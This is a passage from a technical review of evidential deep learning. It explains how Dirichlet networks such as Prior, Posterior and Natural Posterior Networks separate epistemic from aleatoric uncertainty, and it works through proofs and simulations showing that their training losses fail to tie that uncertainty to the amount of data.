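- the expected squared distance between π and the correct label, which equals Σ (y_k − m_k)² + G/(α0 + 1)

In the last formula, y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and G is 1 − Σ m_k², as in the variance split. They chose the squared distance because, in their trials, the other two losses produced excessive evidence and less stable results. They left the theoretical explanation to later work.

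A second loss term penalises evidence for the wrong classes. Sensoy and colleagues illustrate the need for it with handwritten digits. A network may learn that a large loop is evidence for a zero, although some sixes have one too. If such sixes are rare, the misleading evidence remains, because reducing the evidence from loops would increase the loss on the zeros more than it would lower the loss on the sixes. The penalty is the KL divergence of the predicted Dirichlet from the flat one, after the parameter of the correct class is reset to 1. Its weight rises from 0.1 in the first pass through the training data to 1 in the tenth. With the full penalty from the start, the outputs for misclassified images might converge to the flat Dirichlet before the network learned to classify them correctly.

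#### One training example

Suppose that a network with two classes, cat and dog, sees a photograph of a cat and outputs 2 units of evidence for cat and 1 for dog. The Dirichlet is Dir(3, 2), with a precision of 5 and a mean of 60% cat. The loss has these parts:

- squared error of the mean: (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.4)² = 0.32
- variance: G/(α0 + 1) = 0.48/6 = 0.08
- penalty at full weight: the divergence of Dir(1, 2) from Dir(1, 1), which is ln 2 − 1/2 = 0.193

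The first two parts make up the expected squared error of 0.40. Gradient descent moves each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss, at a rate given by the slope of the loss:

| Part of the loss | Cat parameter | Dog parameter | Effect on α0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected squared error | +0.147 | −0.187 | −0.040 |
| Penalty at full weight | 0 | −0.250 | −0.250 |
| Both | +0.147 | −0.437 | −0.290 |

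The network learns to remove more evidence for dog than it adds for cat, so α0 falls at first. This happens even though the variance part alone would push α0 up, because raising α0 always lowers the expected squared error if the mean stays at 60%.

The direction changes once the dog evidence has gone. At Dir(3, 1) the penalty is zero, because it ignores evidence for the correct class, and the squared error raises the cat parameter at a rate of 0.09. For Dir(a, 1) the loss is 4/((a + 1)(a + 2)), which keeps falling as a grows, although its slope is less than 0.00001 by Dir(99, 1). No finite α0 minimises this loss for a photograph that always has the same label. The α0 that the network reaches depends on the length of training, regularisation and the other photographs used to train the same weights.

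### Evidence from a density

Charpentier and colleagues wanted α0 to fall away from the training data without any OOD examples. Their Posterior Network computes α in three steps:

1. An encoder network maps the input to a short list of numbers, z, called its latent features.
2. For each class, a normalizing flow estimates the density p(z | k) of that class's training examples at z. A normalizing flow reshapes a simple distribution, such as a bell curve, into a more complicated one whose density remains easy to calculate.
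3. The density times the number of training examples in the class, N_k, serves as the evidence: α_k = 1 + N_k × p(z | k).

A density must integrate to 1, so the evidence for class k, integrated over the whole latent space, always equals N_k, the number of training examples in that class. Charpentier and colleagues call this a certainty budget. Raising the evidence near the training examples lowers it elsewhere, and where the density is close to zero, the output is close to the flat Dirichlet. The output layers in the first two methods don't use the number of training examples.

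The evidence is still not a count of similar examples, because a density depends on the scale of the latent features. Suppose a class has 5,000 training examples whose six latent features follow independent normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. The density at the centre is 0.0040, so the evidence there is 5,000 × 0.0040 = 20. If the encoder halves every feature, the density rises by a factor of 2^6 = 64 and the evidence at the centre becomes 1,290, even though the data and their classes are the same.

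Charpentier and colleagues follow the encoder with batch normalisation, which rescales each feature to a standard spread. This limits the problem, although examples of a single class can still contract into a tight cluster. They added the step for stability. When they fitted the densities to an already trained encoder on a dataset of electric-motor measurements, accuracy was 98% with batch normalisation and 15% without it.

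#### The loss and its relation to Prior Networks

The loss is the expected cross-entropy, which Sensoy and colleagues had rejected, minus a small multiple of the differential entropy:

loss = ψ(α0) − ψ(α_y) − λ × differential entropy

The first two terms favour more evidence for the correct class. For large parameters they are close to −ln m_y + (1 − m_y)/(2α_y), which is ordinary cross-entropy plus a term that shrinks as α_y grows. The entropy term favours a flatter Dirichlet. If the network could output any α for a single labelled example, the loss with λ = 1 would be lowest at the flat prior plus one observation, which is the posterior given by Bayes' rule. Charpentier and colleagues set λ to 0.00001 and report that changing it had fairly little effect on the results.

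This loss is closely related to the reversed loss of Prior Networks. An appendix by Malinin and Gales splits the reversed divergence into β times the expected cross-entropy minus the differential entropy. Dividing by β gives the Posterior Network loss with λ = 1/β. On training data, a λ of 0.00001 therefore corresponds to a Prior Network with β = 100,000, and with an unconstrained output layer the loss would be lowest at a precision of 100,000 + K on every training input. The two methods differ mainly in how they produce low precision. A Prior Network learns it from OOD examples, whereas a Posterior Network gets it from an output layer in which evidence has to follow a density.

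#### Natural Posterior Networks

A separate density for each class becomes expensive when there are many classes. Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Posterior Network*, replaced these with a single density for all the training data. An ordinary softmax layer supplies a probability χ_k for each class, and the density supplies the total evidence n:

α_k = 1 + n × χ_k

The precision is K + n, so it depends on the amount of evidence n and not on the class probabilities χ, which come from a separate part of the network. The mean prediction moves from χ towards equal probabilities as n falls. For example, with three classes and χ = (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), the mean probability of the first class is 88% when n = 97 and 62% when n = 3.

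The total budget no longer has to equal the number of training examples. Charpentier and colleagues increase it with the number of latent features because this helped the density cover the larger space, so α0 is again partly a design setting. The loss has the same form as before, with λ chosen by trying several values. The method can also predict quantities and counts, using other distributions in place of the Dirichlet.

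Charpentier and colleagues prove that the evidence for almost any input approaches zero as the input is scaled towards infinity, under conditions on the encoder and the density that they consider realistic. The proof concerns inputs extremely far from the training data. For ordinary unfamiliar images, the evidence depends on which features the encoder keeps. They give the example of a network that classifies objects by shape and doesn't need colour. Its latent features may not change with colour, so the evidence would stay high for objects in colours absent from the training data.

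### The methods compared

| Method | OOD data | Prior | Loss | Epistemic measure reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Network (2018) | Yes | None; flat target for OOD data | KL divergence from target to output, sometimes with cross-entropy | Mutual information and differential entropy |
| Prior Network (2019) | Yes | None; flat target for OOD data | KL divergence from output to target | Mutual information |
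| Method of Sensoy et al. | No | Flat Dirichlet | Expected squared error plus a penalty on misleading evidence | Vacuity, but the comparisons use the entropy of the mean |
| Posterior Network | No | Flat Dirichlet | Expected cross-entropy minus weighted differential entropy | α0 |
| Natural Posterior Network | No | Flat Dirichlet | As for Posterior Networks, with a tuned weight | Total evidence, n |

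The papers evaluate different quantities, so their results are hard to compare. Sensoy and colleagues measure epistemic uncertainty by vacuity, but they compare their network with other methods by the entropy of the mean prediction, because vacuity is not defined for those methods. That entropy measures total uncertainty, so the comparisons do not test the epistemic part separately. In Posterior Networks, a low α0 indicates an unfamiliar input. When the number of classes is fixed, this ranks inputs in the same order as vacuity.

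### Reading a pretrained model's logits as evidence

All these methods require a special training procedure. Some recent methods instead take a model already trained with cross-entropy or a similar loss and interpret its logits as evidence. The scaling problem then returns, because nothing in the original training gives the common level of the logits a meaning.

#### Image and text models

CLIP is a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. To classify a photograph, it compares the image with a description of each class, such as "a photo of a dog". The score is a cosine similarity between −1 and 1, and the logit is this similarity divided by a temperature, τ. Lu, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, found that CLIP is often less uncertain about adversarial images than about the originals. To correct this, they fine-tune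 it with a loss that compares whole Dirichlet distributions, which they define by

α_k = exp((similarity + 1)/τ′), with τ′ = 0.07

Adding 1 to the similarity keeps every parameter at or above 1. It does not change the mean, but it multiplies every α_k by exp(1/0.07), or about 1.6 million. For a similarity of 0.25, it raises α_k from 36 to 57 million. Lu and colleagues measure epistemic uncertainty as K/(α0 + K), which is about 0.00000002 for ten classes that all have this similarity. The constants τ′ and 1 thus fix the scale of α0 before fine-tuning, and the absolute values cannot represent amounts of data. The mean equals CLIP's own prediction only if τ′ equals τ, and it is less confident with the τ′ that Lu and colleagues use.

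Differences in α0 between images may still be informative. CLIP is trained to match each image with the right text and each text with the right image. The second task compares different images, so the model cannot raise all the similarities of one image equally without affecting the loss, as an ordinary classifier could. The loss stays the same only if all similarities for all images shift by the same amount. Relative values of α0 may be enough for fine-tuning that compares an image with an altered copy of itself.

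#### Language models

A language model produces a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax turns these logits into probabilities for the next token. In *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that these probabilities don't show whether the model lacks knowledge or the question has many good answers. Asked to name a president, a Llama 2 model gave its most likely first token a probability of only 0.377, because it knew many presidents. The paper also compares a question that appeared three times in training, with three different answers, to one that appeared 3,000 times with the same three answers. The probabilities may be equal, but Ma, Chen and colleagues expect the logits to be higher in the second case.

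They therefore use the K largest logits directly as α, without the exponential. The aleatoric part is the expected entropy of this Dirichlet. The epistemic part is K/Σ(α_k + 1), which is the vacuity of a different Dirichlet, with 1 added to every parameter. It simplifies to 1/(1 + a), where a is the average of the K largest logits, so it falls when all the logits rise by the same amount, even though such a shift doesn't change the cross-entropy.

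Ma and colleagues acknowledge this with their own example. Logits of (20, 18) and (30, 28) both give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, but their epistemic measure is 0.050 for the first pair and 0.033 for the second. The mean of the Dirichlet is also far from the model's prediction. For the first pair, it gives the first class a probability of 20/38, or 0.53, while the model predicts 0.88.

They nevertheless argue that training constrains the level of the logits. They rewrite cross-entropy as a loss like those used in evidential deep learning plus a remainder, and interpret the remainder as a limit on the logits' size. The algebra is correct but does not support the conclusion. If the first token is the right one, raising the logits from (20, 18) to (30, 28) increases the evidential term from 0.644 to 0.660 and lowers the remainder from −0.517 to −0.533. Their sum, the cross-entropy, stays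 at 0.127, so minimising it does not favour either level. In practice α0 depends on the model's architecture, its starting weights, its regularisation and the choice of K.

The level of the logits might still be related to what a model knows as a side effect of training, and the experiments give some support for this. Ma and colleagues combined the two parts into one reliability score and used it to identify wrong answers to a set of questions about common misconceptions. The score's AUROC was 0.70 to 0.80 across six Llama models, 0.02 to 0.07 above the best alternative they tested. Either the logits contain useful information that the probabilities lack, or the score combines the same information better. Neither explanation requires α0 to count evidence, and α0 values from two models would not be comparable.

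*Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (2025) trains a Dirichlet student on a teacher's predictions, so α0 comes from the student's training rather than from existing logits. For commercial models whose logits are not available, *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) trains a second model, called a proxy, to reproduce the first one's responses. It then passes the proxy's K largest logits through ReLU and uses the results as α. The precision α0 therefore depends on the level of the proxy's logits, and two proxies with identical probabilities for every token could still assign different epistemic uncertainty to the same answer.

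## Proofs about what the training objectives reward

Labels can be used to check predicted probabilities. If a network gives its leading class 90% on a large group of photographs but is right on only 60% of them, its probabilities are wrong. Cross-entropy and squared error use labels to penalize such errors. Both are strictly proper, which means that only the true probabilities minimize the expected loss. Since 2022, several papers have examined whether a loss can give the same guarantee for a Dirichlet distribution, and most of the results are negative.

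### Why labels cannot test a second-order distribution

Standard methods can fit a Dirichlet distribution to a sample of probability vectors drawn from it. Bengs and colleagues point out that no such sample can exist for a classifier's input, because each input has a single fixed vector of class probabilities, π, and the training data contain only labels drawn from π.

The probability of a single label depends only on the Dirichlet's mean, so a single label carries no information about the spread. The probability of a pair of labels does depend on the spread, as in Savage's reply to Popper, but scoring pairs would not help. Two tosses of a fair coin both land heads 25% of the time. Dir(5, 5) predicts 27%, while a distribution with all its probability on a fair coin predicts exactly 25%. The distribution with no spread therefore gets the better average score, even for a learner that has seen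 only a few tosses.

### Averaging a loss over the Dirichlet

Several methods take an ordinary loss L(π, y), where y is the correct class, and average it over the Dirichlet. Cross-entropy and squared error are both convex in π, which means that a straight line between two points on the graph never passes below it. For a convex loss, Jensen's inequality gives

E[L(π, y)] ≥ L(m, y)

The right-hand side is the loss of a distribution that puts all its probability on the mean m. Concentrating the Dirichlet at its mean therefore never raises the loss, whichever label occurs.

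Suppose a coin lands heads in three of four tosses. Bayes' rule with a flat prior gives Dir(4, 2), whose average cross-entropy on these four tosses is 0.658 nats. Dir(300, 100) scores 0.564, and a distribution with all its probability on 75% heads reaches the minimum of 0.562. Minimizing this loss therefore leaves no epistemic uncertainty about the coin's bias, even after only four tosses. Bengs and colleagues prove that the same holds for every sample size.

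They compare this effect with a similar one in ordinary forecasting. Suppose rain has a 70% chance each day, and a forecaster must announce either "rain" or "dry". A forecaster who announces rain at random on 70% of days will be wrong 42% of the time, while one who always announces rain will be wrong only 30% of the time. Scoring forecasts by the number of errors therefore rewards forecasters for hiding their uncertainty.

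*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) extends the result from coins to networks, including networks that predict quantities and counts. If a network can output any distribution for each training input, one of its optimal solutions puts all the probability on a single π for each input.

Scoring all the data at once leads to the same collapse. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis, 2026) treats the chance that a user clicks on a search result as the product of two probabilities, one for the result's position and one for its relevance. Each probability has its own Beta distribution, and training maximises the probability of all recorded clicks, averaged over these distributions. An average can't exceed the largest value being averaged, so the optimum again puts all the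 probability on the best-fitting values.

#### Scoring only the mean

Other methods score the mean prediction, L(m, y), instead of averaging the loss. Jürgens and colleagues prove that the optimal Dirichlet is then not unique, because all Dirichlets with the same mean have the same loss. This is the same scaling problem that cross-entropy has.

A penalty can break the tie between Dirichlets with the same mean. A very small penalty that favours high differential entropy selects the flattest Dirichlet with the best-fitting mean. This works out to Dir(1, 1) for a mean of 50% and about Dir(8.3, 0.9) for a mean of 90%. The precision rises from 2 to about 9.3 only because the mean has changed, and it doesn't depend on the number of training examples.

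### No second-order loss is strictly proper

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) asked whether another loss might avoid these problems. Suppose a learner's belief about π is the second-order distribution Q, and the learner reports R, which may differ from Q. A strictly proper second-order loss would have its lowest expected value only when R = Q.

No such loss exists if it compares R with a single label. Write L(R, y) for the loss when label y occurs. Under the belief Q, the expected loss is

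Σ m_y L(R, y)

where m is the mean of Q. Two beliefs with the same mean therefore assign the same expected loss to every report, so the same reports are best for both. Dir(1, 1) and Dir(501, 501) have the same mean, and no loss can make honesty the unique best choice for someone who holds either belief.

Bengs and colleagues state a stronger theorem in the 2023 paper. A loss is proper if the honest report at least ties for the best score, and the theorem gives two sets of conditions under which a loss cannot be proper. The first half of the theorem is false as stated. With two classes, the squared error of the mean prediction meets the first set of conditions but is still proper, because every report with the right mean ties for the best score. The proof needs a belief that gives one class a probability below a certain bound, but the bound depends on the belief. For squared error, the bound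 is always half that probability, so no belief meets the requirement. The conclusion about strictly proper losses does not depend on this step.

Bengs and colleagues conclude that learning a second-order distribution must be Bayesian and start from a prior. Shen and colleagues reply that the result applies only to losses that compare the prediction with labels. The result does not apply to distillation, because the ensemble members' probability vectors are a sample from the distribution that the student is supposed to learn.

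### The optimum with a penalty

Most Dirichlet networks avoid complete collapse by adding a penalty for moving away from the flat Dirichlet. With expected cross-entropy, the loss is

E[−ln π_y] + λ × KL[Dir(α) ‖ Dir(1, …, 1)]

Shen and colleagues show that this loss is equivalent to those of Posterior Networks and Natural Posterior Networks, and to the reversed loss of Prior Networks on in-distribution data. It is also the loss of Belief Matching, a method that derived it from approximate Bayesian inference. Let η(x) be the true label distribution for input x, and let ν = 1/λ. Their theorem gives the best possible output as

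Dir(1 + ν·η(x))

Each parameter α_k is therefore 1 plus the product of ν and the true probability of class k. With a different Dirichlet prior, the prior's parameter for class k replaces the 1.

Apart from a constant factor and an added constant, the loss for a single label y is the KL divergence from the network's output to a target Dirichlet, which has a parameter of 1 + ν for class y and 1 for every other class. The target's log density is ν ln π_y plus a constant. Averaging over labels gives ν Σ η_k ln π_k plus a constant, which is the log density of Dir(1 + ν·η) up to another constant. The average loss is therefore lowest when the network outputs Dir(1 + ν·η).

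The formula depends on the true label distribution and a number ν chosen by the developer, but not on the amount of training data. Suppose there are 10 classes, ν is 100, and every photograph has a perfectly predictable label. The optimal output is then 101 for the correct class and 1 for each of the other nine. Its precision is 110, and its mean gives the correct class a probability of only 92%. The aleatoric uncertainty is 0.428 nats and the epistemic uncertainty is 0.035 nats. With unlimited data and no randomness in the labels, both should be zero.

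The error depends on ν:

| ν | α0 | Mean for correct class | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 55% | 1.487 | 0.190 |
| 100 | 110 | 91.8% | 0.428 | 0.035 |
| 1,000 | 1,010 | 99.1% | 0.067 | 0.004 |
| 10,000 | 10,010 | 99.9% | 0.009 | 0.0004 |

A large ν brings both numbers close to zero, which is right for this example. But the loss would favour the same high precision even if the training set contained only ten photographs.

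The theorem also covers squared error but gives no formula for α. If the network could output any second-order distribution, the best density would be proportional to exp(−ν Σ (π_k − η_k)²), a bell curve centred on the true label distribution and cut off at the edges of the triangle. Its width depends on ν, again not on the amount of data. Shen and colleagues exclude a later variant that adjusts the squared error using Fisher information, because their proof does not work for it. The original Prior Networks loss also has a different optimum, because it fits a mixture of the targets for the different labels.

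#### The same precision for every familiar input

The optimal precision is K + ν for every in-distribution input, as it is for the targets of Prior Networks. In the variance split, the ratio of the aleatoric part to the epistemic part equals the precision α0, so if α0 is constant, the two parts rank all in-distribution inputs in the same order. Both the ratio and the ranking are calculated from the formula and are not results in the paper.

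With 10 classes and ν = 100, the aleatoric part of the variance is 0.155 for a photograph whose label is certain and 0.892 for one whose label is equally likely to be any of the ten. The epistemic part is 0.0014 for the first photograph and 0.0081 for the second. Both parts are 5.8 times as large for the ambiguous photograph, although the data are unlimited in both cases.

Other measures vary even less. Vacuity and the expected pairwise KL divergence are each constant across in-distribution inputs. Mutual information ranges only from 0.035 to 0.040 nats and is highest for the photograph with ten equally likely labels.

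#### Why more data does not overcome the prior

In ordinary Bayesian inference, the prior applies once to the whole dataset, so its influence fades as observations accumulate. Bengs and colleagues note that these losses apply the penalty to each example. The pull towards the flat Dirichlet therefore grows as fast as the evidence from the data, so its influence does not fade.

For a coin tossed N times, setting λ = 1/N would fix this. Then ν equals N, and multiplying the observed frequencies by N recovers the counts n. The optimum is Dir(1 + n), the exact Bayesian posterior. Bengs and colleagues consider letting λ fall with the sample size, but object that the developer would then be setting the uncertainty from outside. For a classifier, N would also have to be the number of training examples relevant to each input, which is unknown.

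### An error in the 2022 proofs

In their 2022 paper, Bengs and colleagues set two requirements for a second-order loss. As the sample grows, the expected epistemic uncertainty must never rise and must fall at some point. With unlimited data, the learned distribution must converge to the true π. The paper contains three theorems about these requirements:

- Without a penalty, the loss fails because the optimum is completely certain for every sample size.
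- If λ is too large, the distribution does not converge to the true π.
- If λ is too small, the optimum is again completely certain for every sample size.

Shen and colleagues found a mistake in the proofs of the second and third theorems. Both proofs use 0 as the differential entropy of a distribution concentrated on one point, but the correct value is −∞. The penalty on such a distribution is therefore infinite for any positive λ, so it can't be the optimum, which makes the third theorem false.

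The first theorem does not use this entropy, so it still holds. The second theorem's conclusion holds in a stronger form, because Dir(1 + η/λ) keeps some spread for every positive λ, not only for large ones.

The formula also shows that a penalised loss can fail the first requirement. For a fair coin with ν = 10, the optimum after one toss is Dir(11, 1) or Dir(1, 11), and the mutual information is 0.035 nats. With unlimited tosses, the optimum is Dir(6, 6), and the mutual information is 0.040 nats. By this calculation, epistemic uncertainty rises as data accumulate.

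### The penalty as an uncertainty budget

Jürgens and colleagues propose a reference distribution for judging whether a Dirichlet has the right width. It is the distribution of predictions an ordinary network would make for one input if it were trained many times, each time on a fresh dataset of the same size from the same source. Its spread shows how much the prediction depends on the particular training set. The reference also depends on the network and the training procedure, so they don't present it as the one true measure of epistemic uncertainty.

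They then rewrite the penalised objective as a constrained one, which minimises the prediction loss while keeping the total penalty over all training inputs below a limit t. Each λ corresponds to some t. They call this limit an "uncertainty budget", though it actually caps certainty, because the penalty grows as the Dirichlets become sharper. The network can distribute the total among its inputs in whatever way lowers the prediction loss, and the total is not tied to the size of the training set.

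Their theorem is that for any source of data, there is some λ and some input for which the learned distribution differs from the reference. This is a weak result because it doesn't rule out another λ for which the two match at every input.

The formula of Shen and colleagues shows why one λ usually cannot make the Dirichlet's spread match the variation between datasets for every input. Suppose the training data contain 100 near-identical photographs of one kind and 10,000 of another, and the labels in each group are split evenly between two classes. The observed frequency of the first class would vary between datasets with a standard deviation of 0.05 in the small group and 0.005 in the large one. Matching the small group requires a ν of 97 and matching the large group requires 9,997, but a single λ gives both groups the same ν.

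### A penalty on misleading evidence

The penalty in the loss of Sensoy and colleagues applies only to evidence for the wrong classes. Shen and colleagues analyze the loss as if the penalty applied to the whole Dirichlet, and this difference changes the result.

Davies, Cerutti and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning*, argue that this penalty ties the precision to misclassification. Near a boundary where classes overlap, evidence for any class is misleading for some examples, so the penalty removes evidence for all the overlapping classes. The network then assigns these examples high epistemic uncertainty because their labels conflict.

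A calculation with two classes supports their argument. Assume unlimited data, squared error and the penalty at full weight, and let all parameters be at least 1, as in the original network. The optimum then depends on how consistent the labels are:

| Labels for this input | Optimal Dirichlet | α0 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% class A | Dir(a, 1), with a growing without limit | No limit |
| 90% class A, 10% class B | About Dir(5.4, 1) | 6.4 |
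| 50% class A, 50% class B | About Dir(1.12, 1.12) | 2.2 |

For the evenly split labels, the mutual information is 0.18 nats, close to the 0.193 of an untested coin. The network therefore assigns almost as much epistemic uncertainty to an input with unlimited data as to one with no data. Unlike with the penalty on the whole Dirichlet, the precision now differs between familiar inputs, but the differences depend on how random their labels are.

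Davies and colleagues mainly used the cross-entropy of the mean prediction instead of squared error. With that loss, the optimum for evenly split labels is exactly the flat Dirichlet, because it minimizes both the prediction loss and the penalty.

They also found that precision differed systematically between classes. In text classification, a simple model given only the precision could sometimes identify the class as accurately as the original classifier. They attribute this to the network confusing some classes with others more often. The pattern was weak or absent in Prior Networks and in a related method that generates its own OOD training data. The comparison is correlational, but the calculation shows how the penalty could cause such a pattern.

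### What the theorems assume

The formula Dir(1 + ν·η(x)) describes the output of a network that can produce any Dirichlet for any input, has unlimited data, and reaches the lowest possible loss. Real training may stop far from this optimum, particularly if ν is very large. The precision then also depends on the length of training and the network's design, which, like ν, do not measure the amount of relevant data.

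Posterior Networks meet the first assumption least well. Their evidence must follow a density, so the output layer may be unable to produce the theorem's optimal α at every input. More training data can also raise the precision through the output layer, even though the loss has the same target for every sample size.

#### Inputs outside the training distribution

The average loss includes only inputs that can occur in the training data. If two networks give identical outputs on all of these inputs, their losses are equal, even if one outputs Dir(1, 1, 1) for an unfamiliar photograph and the other outputs Dir(1000, 1, 1). The theorems therefore do not predict a network's precision on OOD inputs, which depends on how the network generalizes and on any restriction built into its output layer.

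Training on OOD examples, as Prior Networks do, adds a flat target for them, with a precision of K instead of K + ν. With the reversed loss, the best output for an input that could come from either source lies between the two targets. Let w(x) be the share of the training weight at x that comes from in-distribution data. Extending the proof above gives an optimum of Dir(1 + w(x)·ν·η(x)), so

α0 = K + w(x)·ν

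By this calculation, the precision measures how common an input is in the in-distribution data relative to the chosen OOD data. This helps distinguish the two sources, so Shen and colleagues compare Dirichlet networks to an existing OOD detector based on an energy score. The precision is unconstrained for inputs that occur in neither source.

### Replies to the critics

*Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) defends the penalised loss by deriving it from a generalised form of Bayes' rule, in which one label adds τ instead of 1 to the parameter of its class. Applied to the flat prior, this rule gives the target Dirichlet from the proof above, so τ is the same quantity as ν.

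This derivation gives the loss a coherent interpretation, but each update uses a single label rather than the whole training set. Liu and colleagues accept that the resulting uncertainty does not fall to zero with unlimited data. They interpret it as distributional uncertainty, the middle level of Malinin and Gales's model, and reserve "epistemic" for uncertainty about the network's weights. This answers the objection that the uncertainty should vanish with more data, but it doesn't show that the uncertainty is high for unfamiliar inputs, where the loss doesn't constrain it.

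Their own method, generalised EDL, changes two settings that are usually fixed. It lowers the total weight of the prior from K towards a chosen constant as the evidence for an input increases, and it sets τ during training to a constant divided by the precision accumulated over the epochs (passes through the data) so far. Unlike Sensoy and colleagues, they apply the penalty to the whole Dirichlet. Neither setting depends directly on the number of training examples, so the method does not restore the link between precision and the amount of data.

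A more modest defence is to treat Dirichlet networks as a heuristic. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis accept the proofs of collapse and show that their own objective has the same flaw. They still use the approach, citing Meinert and colleagues' argument that its output can be a reasonable proxy for epistemic uncertainty even if it is not an exact measure. On this view, the proxy has to be tested for each application. The proofs don't contradict this, since they concern the optimum of the loss and a network may give useful outputs without reaching it.

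Many applications also need only a ranking of inputs. Jürgens and colleagues, who are among the critics, give OOD detection as an example. They suggest this is why Dirichlet networks often perform well on such tasks, and that the scores may estimate how densely the training data cover the features near an input. Choosing which examples to label also requires only a ranking, but the inputs to be ranked may all be familiar ones. For familiar inputs, the optimal precision is either the same for every input or, with the original penalty of Sensoy and colleagues, lower where labels conflict. Neither pattern identifies the inputs about which the network has the least data.

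## Experiments that vary the amount of data or the label noise

A proof about a loss describes its minimum, which real training may never reach, so researchers have also trained networks and measured their outputs. Nobody can observe the true uncertainty about a photograph, but an experimenter can change it in a known direction. Training on more examples should lower epistemic uncertainty and leave aleatoric uncertainty unchanged. Replacing some training labels with random ones should raise only aleatoric uncertainty. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, illustrates the effect of more data with a classifier whose epistemic uncertainty falls while its aleatoric uncertainty stays roughly constant.

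Exact Bayesian updating for a coin shows how closely a correct method follows these patterns. The table assumes a flat prior and a proportion of heads that exactly matches the coin's true bias. All values are in nats.

| Coin | Tosses | Aleatoric | Epistemic | True entropy of a toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% heads | 10 | 0.412 | 0.038 | 0.325 |
| 90% heads | 1,000 | 0.326 | 0.0005 | 0.325 |
| Fair | 10 | 0.653 | 0.040 | 0.693 |
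| Fair | 1,000 | 0.693 | 0.0005 | 0.693 |

With a hundred times more tosses, the epistemic part falls by a factor of about 80. It is almost the same for the biased coin and the fair one. As tosses accumulate, the aleatoric part falls for the biased coin and rises for the fair one, because at first it depends on the prior, but its average over all the biases that the prior allows stays constant at 0.5 nats. The aleatoric part can therefore change with the number of tosses even when the inference is correct.

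Label noise leaves epistemic uncertainty almost unchanged only under measures such as mutual information. In the variance split, the epistemic part after 1,000 tosses is 2.8 times as large for the fair coin as for the biased one.

These experiments can show that a measure is mislabeled, for example if "epistemic" uncertainty stays the same however much data a network is trained on. They reveal little about how the measure behaves on unfamiliar inputs, because the test inputs usually come from the same source as the training data. A score that doesn't change with the size of the training set may still be higher for unfamiliar photographs than for familiar ones.

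### Simulated coin tosses

Bengs and colleagues simulated two coins alongside their 2022 proofs, one fair and one that lands on a given side 5% of the time. For each sample of tosses, they searched for the second-order distribution that minimized squared error plus a penalty, with weight λ, for differing from the flat distribution. They considered only mixtures of two Dirichlets to keep the search manageable.

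They measured the remaining uncertainty by dividing the possible biases into 1,000 bins and computing the Shannon entropy over the bins. The flat distribution has an entropy of 9.97 bits, and zero means that one bin holds all the probability. These are some of their averages over ten runs:

| λ | Coin | 10 tosses | 1,000 tosses | 100,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | Fair | 0 | 0 | 0 |
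| 0.00001 | 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | Fair | 7.38 | 4.87 | 1.58 |
| 0.1 | 5% | 7.52 | 4.85 | 1.55 |
| 10 | Fair | 9.96 | 8.19 | 4.87 |
| 10 | 5% | 9.91 | 7.51 | 4.85 |

After only ten tosses, the smallest penalty gives complete certainty and the largest gives almost complete ignorance. A version with three classes produced the same contrast. Bengs and colleagues conclude that λ sets the uncertainty more or less arbitrarily, and the table supports this conclusion.

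For every λ of 0.1 or more, uncertainty decreases as the sample grows, although they also conclude that it does not. From 100 tosses upwards, the fair-coin values closely match a bell curve with a variance of λ/(2N), where N is the number of tosses. This is why λ = 0.1 with 1,000 tosses and λ = 10 with 100,000 tosses both give 4.87 bits. Such a curve is optimal if the loss includes the penalty once for the whole sample. The paper's formula includes it once for every toss, which for λ = 0.1 would give the fair coin about 9.7 bits at any large sample size. The simulation therefore appears to use a different objective from the theorems, and under the simulation's objective uncertainty falls with more data, as it should.

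Even then, no single λ suits both coins. Across samples, the observed share of heads has a variance of θ(1 − θ)/N, where θ is the true chance of heads. Matching this variance requires a λ of 0.5 for the fair coin and 0.095 for the 5% coin. With one fixed λ, the two coins get almost the same epistemic uncertainty once the sample is large, even though the 5% coin's chance of heads is easier to estimate precisely.

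### A known probability curve

A classifier has to learn a different probability for each input. Jürgens and colleagues simulated this with a single numerical input x and two classes. The true probability of the first class was

θ(x) = 0.5 + 0.4 sin 2πx

The training inputs lay between 0 and 0.5, where θ rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and falls back. The test inputs ranged from 0 to 1, so half of that range contained no training data. Because the labels are so random, even this simple curve takes many examples to estimate precisely.

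Jürgens and colleagues estimated their reference distribution by drawing 100 fresh training sets of the same size and training an ordinary network on each. They then trained Dirichlet networks of the same design on one training set and compared the widths of the 95% intervals. They did this for training sets of 100, 500 and 1,000 points.

Without a penalty, averaging cross-entropy over the Dirichlet produced very narrow intervals, close to the complete certainty that the proofs predict. A penalty with λ = 0.01 widened them, but the intervals still differed substantially from the reference, especially where there was no training data. Jürgens and colleagues also measured the distance between the two distributions at 100 points for six values of λ from 0 to 0.5. The distance remained relatively large inside and outside the training range, and changing λ had little effect on the pattern.

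The formula of Shen and colleagues helps explain the mismatch. With λ = 0.01, the optimal output where θ is 0.5 is Dir(51, 51) for any sample size, and its central 95% interval runs from about 0.40 to 0.60. But the reference distribution should usually be about three times as wide for 100 training points as for 1,000.

In a second simulation, Jürgens and colleagues tested whether the Dirichlet parameters would converge with longer training. They trained 40 networks on the same 1,000 points, each with different random starting weights, for up to 15,000 epochs instead of the earlier 5,000. With the averaged loss and no penalty, the parameters were still growing at the end, so the reported epistemic uncertainty depended on when training stopped. With the penalty, the parameters grew much more slowly.

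When the loss scored only the mean prediction, the parameters instead varied widely between the 40 runs. All these networks had the same training data, so their epistemic uncertainty differed only because of their starting weights. Adding the penalty greatly reduced this variation.

#### Is resampling the right reference?

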